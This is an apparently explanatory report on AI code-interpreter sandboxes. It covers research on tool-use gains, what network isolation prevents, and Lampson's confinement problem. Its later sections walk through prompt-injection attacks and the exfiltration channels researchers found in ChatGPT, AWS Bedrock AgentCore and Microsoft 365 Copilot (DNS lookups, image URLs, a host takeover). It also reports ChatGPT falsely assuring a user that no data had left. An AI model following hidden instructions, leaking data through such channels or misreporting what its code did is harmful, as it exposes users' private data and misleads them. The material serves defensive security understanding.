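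Lin and Xu also formally prove that a tool lets a model produce answers it otherwise could not. They imagine a function that returns a random-looking string of *m* bits for each input. A model with the tool can look up the string, while a model without it can only guess, with a 1 in 2^*m* chance of being right. The proof depends on an idealised function with no steps to follow. Real functions of this kind, such as SHA-256, which programmers use to fingerprint files, follow published steps that a model could in principle write out, so the argument about length matters more in practice.

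Simulation helps when the answer depends on chance. If the manager wants to know how many umbrellas to stock, a program can draw daily sales at random from the past two years, simulate 10,000 months and count how often the shop sells out. More runs make the estimate steadier, but they cannot show whether next year will resemble the last two.

Code also lets a model work with files it has not read in full. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave a model industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens and asked it to extract specific information. The model searched the files for the word "infringement", opened the lines around the matches and wrote a script to pair each infringement with an industry, so it never had to load the whole text.

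Finally, a model can use code to test its own answers. Cheng and colleagues asked a model for three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. A script showed that the sentences in its first attempt were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and repeated the word "the". The model then wrote a program that combined parts of sentences and found 363 sets that met both conditions. The program could not check whether the history was accurate.

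### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's later coding assistant. The model was shown a few solved problems before each new one. In the baseline, the example solutions were written as prose reasoning. In the other version, they were programs, and a Python interpreter ran the program the model wrote in reply. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model solved 65.6 percent with prose and 72.0 percent with code.

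The gap widened when Gao and colleagues replaced a number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. The model's score fell to 23.1 percent when it reasoned in prose, while it still solved 61.2 percent with code. In 16 of the 25 questions they checked, the model's written reasoning was almost identical before and after the change, which suggests that it mainly failed at the arithmetic.

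Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five sets of maths problems and three of financial questions, and found that writing programs instead of prose raised scores by an average of about 12 percentage points. On FinQA, which asks about company reports and often involves figures in the millions, Codex's score rose from 40.4 to 64.5 percent, even though the researchers marked the prose answers more leniently. They also tried correcting the sums in the model's prose with a calculator, but this raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for programs. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the rigid way they applied the calculator, after the model had finished writing.

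In both studies, the model normally wrote one program and could not repair it. ChatGPT's code interpreter returned the output to the model, which could then try again. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4 scored 42.2 percent without the interpreter and 69.7 percent with it.

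That comparison probably overstates the effect of running code. GPT-4 reached 50.4 percent without an interpreter when prompted to reason step by step. OpenAI may also have trained the interpreter's model further, since early users told Latent Space that it seemed better than ordinary GPT-4 even when it wrote no code. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by varying how much code the same model could use. Its accuracy was 6.9 points higher with a single block of code than with none, and higher still with no limit.

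Having the model check its answers with code then raised the score to 73.5 percent, while having it check them in prose lowered the score slightly, to 69.3 percent. Generating 16 solutions and taking a vote that gave more weight to checked answers brought the score to 84.3 percent. About 96 percent of the answers that passed a code check were right. Geometry scores rose only 0.6 points with checking, perhaps because many geometry problems depend on diagrams.

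### Results since 2025

By 2025, researchers were using reinforcement learning to train models to work with an interpreter. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one with an interpreter and one with text alone. They first trained both versions on worked solutions, and they tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

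The version with the interpreter scored 67.0 percent on the 2024 exam, and the text version scored 40.0 percent. On the 2025 exam, they scored 49.3 and 36.7 percent. The interpreter version needed 400 training steps, while the text version needed 1,080. By the end, the interpreter version's answers were about 40 percent shorter than before reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct final answers, not for working code, yet it learned to repair programs that had failed.

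This improvement came partly from access to the interpreter and partly from practice during reinforcement learning. After studying the worked solutions but before reinforcement learning, the model with the interpreter scored 40.9 percent on the 2024 exam and 34.5 percent on the 2025 exam, close to the fully trained text version.

Lin and Xu tested whether code lets a model solve problems that it would otherwise never solve, however often it tried. They took 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection and gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts at each. The model solved 15.4 percent of the 512 problems only with an interpreter and 1.8 percent only in text. Even on the most abstract problems, where there is little to calculate, it did about 9 points better with the interpreter. On one problem, it worked out a candidate answer of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically on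 others and then turned to a proof.

These figures reflect both the interpreter and extra training, because Lin and Xu trained the interpreter model with reinforcement learning and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B. They cite earlier research in which training on text alone did not increase how much a model could solve when given many attempts. The interpreter is therefore the more likely explanation, but a text model with the same training would have been a better baseline.

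Running code more often does not always help. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage the model to run code earlier, the average number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same. Faulty runs can harm a model's reasoning, and *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a way to remove them while the model is still working, without further training. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) examines what makes the use of code effective.

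Stronger models leave little room for improvement on these exams. OpenAI (2025) reported that its model o4-mini scored 99.5 percent on AIME 2025 with Python and 92.7 percent without tools, a difference of about two questions out of 30. The larger o3 scored 98.4 percent with Python. OpenAI warned against comparing the Python scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier.

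Some published scores "with tools" don't show what a model can do in a closed sandbox, because the tools include web browsing. OpenAI also tested these models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with both Python and browsing. A browsing model can sometimes find the exact answer online, so OpenAI blocked certain sites and had another model look for cheating. Even with these precautions, any gain could come from the web instead of the code.

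### One sandbox, seven models

Cheng and colleagues tested seven models in six fields, once with text alone and once with a general-purpose Linux sandbox. The sandbox had internet access, so the results are limited evidence about offline work. The researchers reworded the questions to stop models from looking up answers and checked a sample of the transcripts by hand. The table gives percentage scores for four of the fields, without and then with the sandbox.

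| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 37.0 → 38.0 | 60.5 → 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 66.3 → 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 | 60.8 → 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 26.2 → 28.2 | 52.3 → 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 40.4 → 35.4 | 60.3 → 61.8 |
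| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 24.6 → 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 10.2 → 9.4 | 8.6 → 10.5 |

The benefit is clearest in mathematics, where six of the seven models gained between 4.2 and 15.5 points. The stronger models spent 43.4 percent of their mathematics turns on heavy computation, which needs no connection, so a sandbox without internet access would probably preserve most of that gain. In chemistry, the models used outside resources in 18.4 percent of their turns, mainly to install specialist software, so some of the improvement would disappear offline.

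GPT-5 and Kimi K2 both got worse at biomedicine with the sandbox, although Cheng and colleagues say that strong models benefit consistently. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, got worse in most fields. It took almost twice as many turns as the others and made little use of the computer. Reinforcement learning inside the sandbox raised its mathematics score there from 32.5 to 53.3 percent. Its score without the sandbox also rose, from 46.0 to 51.0 percent, so some of what it learned carried over to plain text.

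With long documents, the models hardly used the internet, and the sandbox mainly saved tokens. When Cheng and colleagues put the documents in the sandbox as files instead of in the prompt, token use fell by 72 to 87 percent in four models they measured. Accuracy changed much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 60.5 percent without a sandbox to 61.8 percent with the files. The researchers also report a gain from 11.9 to 61.8 percent for Claude, but the 11.9 percent came from giving it a sandbox while leaving the documents in its prompt. Since Claude scored 60.5 percent without a sandbox, the low score seems to reflect a problem with that arrangement more than difficulty reading long texts.

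### What stays out of reach offline

Running code cannot recover a fact that is in neither the model's training data nor the sandbox. The user has to upload it, as with the manager's exchange rates, and the results are then only as current as the file. The same goes for price lists, new laws and software manuals published after the model's training.

Missing software is a less strict limit, because a model can write some of it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' chemistry tasks, a model had the names of compounds but needed their structures, so it installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures. Without internet access, both installations would have failed, and the model would have had to write its own converter, with a greater risk of mistakes, or ask the user for a copy of OPSIN.

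The usefulness of a closed sandbox therefore depends heavily on its preinstalled libraries. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model used SymPy, which solves equations symbolically, more than any other library. ChatGPT's 2023 sandbox also included software for reading text in scanned images and editing video. But a provider cannot predict every need, and preinstalling software for many of them takes storage space. Cheng and colleagues put the storage for thousands of programming tasks, each with its own software ready to use, at up to 6 terabytes. Their own sandbox needed about 1.1 gigabytes because models could download the rest.

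Users can fill some of these gaps themselves. Willison, who uploaded Deno and Lua to the early code interpreter, also published instructions for compiling the programming language PHP into a single 38.9 MB file, well under the upload limit. The shop manager probably couldn't do this without help.

A model in a closed sandbox with no connectors cannot use live services, whatever the user uploads. It cannot check whether a website is working, read the current stock level from a supplier's system or place an order. It can write a program to do these things and test it against an imitation, for example by running a small web server inside the sandbox. The test will catch many mistakes in the program, but it won't show whether the supplier has recently changed its system.

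Much programming can be done offline once the necessary software is installed. In July 2025, OpenAI revised SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance programming jobs, so that the tasks no longer needed an internet connection while they ran. According to OpenAI, this removed a main source of variation in the scores.

Hardware is the remaining limit. A sandbox with one processor and 5 GiB of memory has more than enough capacity to analyse a shop's sales, but it cannot train a large language model or run a detailed climate simulation. An offline program is limited to the machine it runs on, because renting more would require a connection and an account.

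### Reasoning behind a firewall

Network isolation limits which systems a program can affect, but it has little effect on how well the model can reason. The large gains in mathematics came from calculating, searching and testing, all of which work offline. Isolation hinders analyses that need data or software missing from the sandbox, though a user can often supply both.

The same applies when the purpose is harmful. A user could upload a copy of a program and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model could run the program in the sandbox, write an attack, read the error message and revise the attack until it worked. A firewall would not prevent this, because the attack and its target are both inside the sandbox. The user could then run the tested attack elsewhere, whereas a model without an interpreter could only have written an untested draft.

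A model can do harmful analysis without attacking a computer. For example, an employer could upload an anonymous staff survey with the personnel records and ask who wrote which answers. If the survey asked for age, department and year of joining, a few lines of code could match many of the responses to one employee each. The sandbox would run this code just as it would run code that adds up sales by region.

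A provider that wants to prevent such results has to restrict which requests the model accepts or what it outputs. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it said it had added training to make the models refuse requests for malware and for help with biological threats. It also used another model to monitor conversations for biological risks. In tests by OpenAI's own red teamers, this monitor flagged about 99 percent of the dangerous conversations. Both measures depend on a model detecting the harm, so a request that looks like ordinary data analysis may get past them.

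## What does network isolation prevent, and what does it leave open?

Network isolation works even when nobody recognises a request as harmful. If the results returned to the user are the only way out of a sandbox, the code inside cannot contact another machine, download a program or send data to a stranger. This holds whether the attempt results from a mistake, a malicious user, a hidden instruction or misbehaviour by the model.

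If the model obeys the hidden line in the sales table, it still cannot send the customers' names over the internet. Blocking downloads also matters, because an attacker may hide only a short instruction in the file and have the model fetch the harmful program from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, a help page for users of claude.ai, warns of two attacks through hidden instructions, both of which need the sandbox's network connection. In one, Claude downloads and runs untrusted code. In the other, it reads private data from a connected source and sends it out.

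Network isolation does not limit which programs run in the sandbox. The user can upload a program, as Willison did with Deno, and the model can write one. The guarantee also holds only if the provider has closed every outbound channel except the one that returns results, which is hard to do.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run a program on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. He wanted to stop a running program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. In a code sandbox, the model's code is the untrusted program, and an attacker who hid instructions in a file takes the place of the program's owner.

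Lampson thought leaks deserved special attention because they are hard to notice. If a program calculates something wrongly, the customer has the wrong result as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign that anything happened.

Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as saving the data in a file the owner can read or sending the owner a message. Others use parts of the system that nobody built for communication. The owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, for example, so a program can encode a few bits of data in the amount it charges.

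A confined program can also send data out through file locks. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to write to the file. The two programs use two more files to stay in step. Another way to signal is to alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, which other programs can detect as changes in speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get the message through.

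Lampson sorted these channels into three groups. Storage channels use files or other stored data, legitimate channels carry information that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill, and covert channels use something never meant to carry information, such as the load on the processor. He argued that a system could block every channel, but only after listing them all, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Confinement is therefore hard to achieve, because a provider that overlooks even one channel, such as DNS lookups, has not confined the code.

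Even a slow channel can leak a valuable secret. At one bit per second, a 16-character password of 128 bits would take about two minutes to leak, while a 100 MB file would take about 25 years. Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less burdensome alternative to closing it, but this protects large files much better than passwords. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels imposes little burden, but closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably.

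For the shop manager, covert channels are probably a smaller worry than the channels the provider built on purpose, such as the model's answer or another tool, which are much easier to use. To read signals from the processor's load, an attacker would need a program running on the same host at the same time.

### What a closed sandbox leaves open

A sandbox without internet access can still return harmful output, such as a forged invoice. The chat application can also leak data when it displays the answer. If a reply includes an image stored at an outside address, the user's browser sends a request to that address, which can contain a customer's name. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists image loading and clickable links among the ways a system can send data out. The application has to block these requests because they come from the user's browser and don't pass through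 the sandbox.

The sandbox's restrictions no longer apply to a file once the user moves it elsewhere. A script that had no network access on the provider's server can use the user's network and passwords when the user runs it at work. A spreadsheet can contain links to outside addresses. Anthropic lets users save Claude's files directly to Google Drive, so colleagues who never saw the conversation may open them.

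The manager may also trust a wrong answer. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in its price list for the model to rank the supplier's umbrellas first. The model recommends them, the manager orders 500, and the supplier profits without stealing any data. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, which documents an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outside connections, warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still cause an incorrect answer. The manager has the evidence Lampson described, but must check the recommendation to notice it.

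Code can also attack the sandbox itself, and a program that takes over the host may reach other customers' data as well as the network. Anthropic says that most of its security work before launching code execution on claude.ai went into protecting its own infrastructure and separating customers from one another.

### What other tools add

The table compares a closed sandbox alone with products that also include web search or connectors that can read and change the user's accounts. It assumes the sandbox has no bugs or forgotten channels.

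| Source of harm | Closed sandbox alone | With web search | With connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Code damages only copies; the answer may be wrong | The answer may also rely on a false page, and a query may reveal a private detail | The model may delete or overwrite originals, or email the wrong person |
| Deliberate misuse | Code cannot reach a victim; the user can take it elsewhere | The user can also collect information about a victim | The user can also have the model send fraudulent messages |
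| Prompt injection | An uploaded file can distort the answer, but code cannot send data out | Web pages can also contain instructions, and queries or page addresses can carry data out | Emails and shared files can also contain instructions, and the model can send data or change records |
| Misbehaviour by the model | Code can attack the sandbox; the answer can mislead the user | The model can also look up material it should not use | The model can also use the accounts in ways nobody asked for |

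Web search sends information out with every query, as the 2023 browsing plugin did with every page request. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, includes Abi Raghuram's September 2025 demonstration of an attack on the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking application. A PDF contained hidden instructions to put a client list into a web address and pass the address to the assistant's search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data could reach the attacker's site without any code execution.

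A provider can reduce the risk by restricting which addresses the model may open. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a version from February 2026 that opened only addresses the user had supplied or that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in search results. It refused addresses the model made up or that came from the code sandbox. This blocked the simplest attack, in which the model adds a customer's name to the end of an address.

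Anthropic warned that some risk remained, and in July 2026 Willison reported an example that Ayush Paul had found. A malicious website could get Claude to follow a series of links on the site and learn the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose. Anthropic then stopped the web-fetching tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

Connectors are harder to restrict in this way because users want them to change things. OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action partly by who can see its effects. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although the model may read private data there that an attacker could then steal. Writing is riskier, especially if an attacker might see the result. Even an email to the user's own inbox can be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office assistant, could send one without approval, and Willison describes how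 images in the message could leak data when the user opened it.

### Getting around a working firewall

In July 2024, a custom GPT brought new software into ChatGPT's offline interpreter without opening a connection from the sandbox. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and tools. Nico Ritschel built this one and gave it an "action" that linked it to a small program he ran on the hosting service Val Town. When a user wanted a Python package, ChatGPT called the action, and Ritschel's program downloaded the package from PyPI, the public collection of Python software.

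The program then divided any large package into pieces of up to 9.5 MB. An action could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT placed on a disk that the interpreter could read. Ritschel instructed the model to join the pieces and install the package. Willison wrote in *pip install GPT* that he had not thought this possible, because the interpreter could not make outbound requests.

The firewall kept the sandbox's code off the network throughout, but ChatGPT fetched the files through another tool and put them in the sandbox. Ritschel's purpose was harmless, and he saved users from uploading packages by hand. But the firewall alone did not keep new programs out of the sandbox. Actions also send information out, since the model has to make a request to receive anything.

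In Ritschel's design, the model had to make each request itself. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets code in an offline sandbox make the requests. The developer marks a tool as callable from code. When the code calls it, the run pauses while the tool layer passes the request to the developer's software, which does the work and returns the result. In Anthropic's example, a script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and reports only those who went over budget. The model receives only that list, not the thousands of individual expenses.

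That sandbox is still closed, but what its code can affect now depends on the developer's tools. If the only tool looks up expenses, the code can do little harm with it. If a tool sends email, a three-line loop could email every customer in the table, and the model would not review each message before it went out. But the developer's software receives every request, so it can check the recipient or limit the number of messages.

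Tool results returned to the sandbox can also be dangerous. Anthropic warns developers that they may contain text that the sandbox could run as code. It prevents code in the sandbox from calling some tools, including those that control a browser and those that come through its connector for outside services, but the model can still call these tools directly.

Lampson's rule was that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. In a chat product, the sandbox returns its results to the model, and the model may have read a stranger's instructions. The provider therefore has to restrict the model's other tools along with its code. Anthropic's Claude Desktop application runs the model's code in a virtual machine, but it runs the software for fetching web pages and using connectors outside that machine. Approval prompts,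 administrators' rules and an allowlist govern the outside tools, and the strength of the virtual machine is not evidence of how well those controls work.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of whether a whole product is open to data theft. The three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If a system has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the model collect private data and send it to the attacker. The elements can come from different tools or from a single one, such as Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

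Removing the private data, the untrusted content, or the way to send data out prevents the theft, but the first two are hard to give up. The analysis needs the private data in the manager's sales table. Untrusted content arrives in ordinary files, and the manager cannot inspect every customer comment. A way to send data out is often unnecessary, and the regional totals here are the same without one.

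Providers can also remove the third element with ordinary software. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises Lockdown Mode because it limits ChatGPT's outbound connections with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

Lockdown Mode restricts more than the code sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so requests do not leave the company's network. The setting also disables agent mode and the research tool, restricts images in answers, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis. OpenAI entirely disables any feature for which it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Administrators of company accounts can still allow selected apps, and OpenAI does not promise that the setting prevents every leak.

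Anthropic has presented evidence that models can resist these attacks when all three elements are present. Willison's August 2026 entry describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, decides whether to allow the model's actions. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 kinds of prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

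This is a strong result, but it does not show that the risk is zero. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent, and real attackers can use methods outside the 72 kinds tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious package whose installation looked like a normal setup step. A sandbox without internet access would stop that package from sending anything out, even if auto mode failed to catch it.

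The trifecta describes only data theft. Even if no data can be sent out, a connector could still delete the sales records. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), whom Willison quotes, therefore set a stricter rule. Once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. A closed sandbox on its own comes close to meeting this rule, apart from what the user does with the answer, but a sandbox combined with an email account does not.

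### Does disabling the network remove the risk "entirely"?

A May 2026 copy of Anthropic's help page for claude.ai told administrators that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely", meaning the risk that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data to outside servers. A note further down the page said that integrations using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, could still communicate regardless of the network setting.

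Both statements can be true only if the first is about the sandbox's own connection. Suppose the manager disables network access but leaves an email connector on. The connector does not use the sandbox's network, so a hidden line can still get the model to email the customers' names to a stranger. The trifecta is still complete because the connector gives the model another way to send data out.

Anthropic's claim is much stronger if the connectors are also turned off, because a successful prompt injection would then have no tool built to reach an outside server. "Entirely" would still be too strong, because the application might load an image from an attacker's address or the provider might have missed a channel.

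Anthropic also called the disabled network a final barrier that would hold even if the sandbox had vulnerabilities. It would hold only if those vulnerabilities did not give the code control of the host.

Anthropic advised organisations to review their MCP connections separately. Administrators on its Team plan also had reason to check the network setting itself, because the page listed network access as off by default in one passage and as on by default for installing packages in another.

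## How have sandboxes described as closed leaked data?

In 2026, researchers described overlooked channels for getting data out of the code interpreters in ChatGPT, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers of all three said that code in these sandboxes could not reach the internet. In earlier tests of Copilot and Google's Gemini, researchers ran their own code inside the sandboxes but could not connect to the internet.

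### ChatGPT's open lookups

At the start of 2026, ChatGPT users had good reason to think an uploaded file would stay inside the product. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published by the security company Check Point Research on 30 March 2026, describes three protections. OpenAI described the code interpreter as unable to make direct outbound network requests. ChatGPT's web search would not put sensitive text from the chat into a query. A custom GPT could send data to an outside service through an action, but ChatGPT first showed the user what it would send and where, and waited for approval.

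The researchers confirmed that ordinary connections from the sandbox failed, but DNS lookups still worked. They used these lookups to send data out and commands back in. The attack needed a single malicious prompt, which a user might paste into a chat because a website had advertised it as a way to unlock paid features. After that, every later message could leak. Depending on the prompt, the attacker could receive the user's own words, text from an uploaded file or the model's conclusions.

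To show the harm, Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked what the results meant. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. The leak also got around OpenAI's rule that builders of custom GPTs cannot read users' conversations.

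Check Point also used the channel to run commands inside the sandbox. The commands and their results never appeared in the chat, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them. The researchers do not claim to have reached the host or other users' sandboxes.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished fixing it on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the report came out. Check Point does not say when OpenAI found the problem or how long the lookups had been available, so outsiders cannot tell how many conversations were at risk.

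OpenAI's description may have been technically accurate, since a lookup goes through a DNS server and so is not a *direct* request to the attacker's machine. But few users would have understood "direct" that way.

### A transfer that ChatGPT did not recognise

The user in the demonstration saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

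According to Check Point, the model acted as if the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about. A model could therefore run code that leaked a patient's name to a stranger, even if it would have refused to email the name.

This is an inference from the model's behaviour, and the attacker's instructions may also have influenced the answer, but it fits the product's design. ChatGPT asked for approval when a custom GPT used an action, because actions exist to send data to other services. It had no such step for the sandbox, which was supposed to be unable to send anything. Because the sandbox was assumed to be isolated, the model was less cautious, ChatGPT did not ask the user for approval, and the model gave a worried user a wrong answer.

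ChatGPT's denial described how the sandbox was meant to work. It was poor evidence of what had happened, because a lookup that carries data out can look like a harmless failure in the results the tool layer returns. Someone would have had to examine the traffic to find out.

Outside testers could also miss the problem. In January 2026, before the fix, Willison reported that ChatGPT's container still could not make outbound network requests, which was true of ordinary connections.

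### Amazon's "complete isolation"

Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services product for building AI agents. Its code interpreter has a public mode with internet access, a VPC mode connected to the customer's private network, and a sandbox mode. According to BeyondTrust (2026), another security company, AWS originally promised that sandbox mode provided "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust praised the separation between the interpreter's Firecracker virtual machines and the host, but code in sandbox mode could still make DNS lookups, which the researchers used to exchange data and commands with an outside server.

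BeyondTrust's demonstration started with instructions hidden in a table, much like the line in the shop manager's sales file. Because the interpreter had permission to read files in the customer's cloud storage, BeyondTrust was able to copy out customer records, access keys and revenue figures, all dummy data it had put there for the test. The sandbox reported throughout that it had no network access.

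How much data a real attacker could have taken depended on the permissions the customer gave the interpreter. The default permissions in AWS's starter toolkit let it read all the files in the account's main storage service and all the account's stored passwords and keys. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the same DNS gap and reported it to AWS in November 2025. The team observed that customers who trust the "sandbox" label often give the interpreter permissions they would never give one with internet access. Like the model in the ChatGPT case, these customers were misled by the promise of isolation, and so did without tight permissions that could have limited a leak.

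BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. On 1 November AWS deployed a fix, but soon withdrew it "due to other factors". On 23 December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the severity 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It had left DNS lookups on so that code in sandbox mode could reach S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS's new documentation described the mode as having only "limited external network access". In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported the company's position, along with advice from Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo to move critical data to VPC mode immediately.

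The need for S3 explains why some lookups had to work, but not why code could look up any name on the internet or why AWS had promised complete isolation. AWS also changed its mind and closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust's report became public and seven and a half months after AWS first heard of the problem.

An independent test on the personal blog haitmg.pl found sandbox mode "heavily tightened". It also found that VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation, still leaked data unless the customer also set up a DNS firewall. If that result is right, a customer who followed AWS's advice in March but didn't set up the firewall was less protected after April than one who stayed in sandbox mode.

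### Control inside the sandbox, and nothing beyond it

Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, has a code interpreter that runs code in virtual machines. Microsoft's documentation says that these machines allow no inbound or outbound traffic, and that this prevents code from sending data out.

Vaisha Bernard of the security company Eye Security tested the sandbox in April 2025 and gained full administrator rights inside it through a flaw in a startup script. In *How we Rooted Copilot*, Bernard (2025) wrote that the benefit of this access was "Absolutely nothing!" The newly accessible folders held no interesting files or logs, the container allowed no outgoing traffic, and Microsoft had closed every known way to break out of it. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 25 July and rated its severity as moderate, which was too low for a reward.

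Google's sandbox also blocked network access. Roni Carta and Justin Gardner tested a preview of Gemini at a Google security event in Las Vegas in 2024. Carta (2025) reports in *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that every attempt to connect out failed, including DNS lookups. Google offered a reward of up to $100,000 for escaping from gVisor, but the researchers looked instead for anything in the sandbox that Google had not meant to put there.

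They found a 579 MB program file, had the sandbox print it in pieces and reassembled it on their own computer. The file contained confidential descriptions of how Google classifies user data and how some of its security systems exchange information, but no user data. After Google's security team approved the sandbox's contents for public view, an automated build step added the descriptions because it wrongly flagged them as possibly needed by the program.

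The data leaked through the output that every user receives, so the leak is not evidence against the network isolation. It shows that a provider has to treat every file in a sandbox as public.

Some Gemini sandboxes also had a link to Google services such as its flight search. Carta and Gardner suspected that code might use this link to read files on Google's internal systems. They could not complete the attack, so the evidence on this point comes from Google's own review, which concluded that code in the sandbox could not make the necessary request. Google treats such code as untrusted and filters each call outside the sandbox.

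### Out through Copilot's host

Bernard's result did not show that Copilot's sandbox was impossible to escape. Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data security company, also gained administrator rights inside it and at first got no further. Lahav could not reach the internet or other users' sessions, and DNS lookups failed, so the method that worked on ChatGPT and AgentCore would have failed here.

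*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how code in the sandbox could contact a service on the host and exploit a flaw in it to take control of the host. The host had internet access because it needed to download software and communicate with the rest of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Lahav first used the host's connection to send out documents that were on their way to the sandbox for analysis. An attacker could also use the connection to send prompts in to the victim's Copilot, which could access the victim's email, files, calendar and chats, and read the replies. Most of that data would never have entered the sandbox. The attack could start when someone uploaded a Word document with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to fill it in.

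Microsoft fixed the flaw before Lahav recorded the demonstration, so the video simulates the connection to the attacker. Lahav says everything else in it is real. The attack could not reach other customers' sandboxes because Azure's separation between customers held.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's promise. If the host is one of the virtual machines described in the documentation, it allowed outbound traffic, and the restriction applied only to the container inside it.

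Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the one inside the sandbox on 19 March and the one on the host by mid-April. It paid $48,000 for the host flaw, which it rated 8.8 out of 10 in severity. The same service ran on other Azure products, so the danger extended beyond Copilot.

### Unguarded supporting services

In all three leaks, the sandbox blocked ordinary connections, but data left through a supporting service that the provider ran for its own purposes and that accepted input from untrusted code. For ChatGPT and AgentCore this was DNS, and for Copilot it was a service that helps the host start containers. Such services are easy to leave off a list of internet connections because nobody installs them to give the code internet access. Lampson's warning that a provider must list every channel before it can close them all also applies to these services.

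To find these gaps, a provider has to watch for traffic arriving outside the sandbox and examine each service the code can contact. Checking that connections fail isn't enough. In BeyondTrust's first test, the command appeared to fail inside the sandbox, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server.

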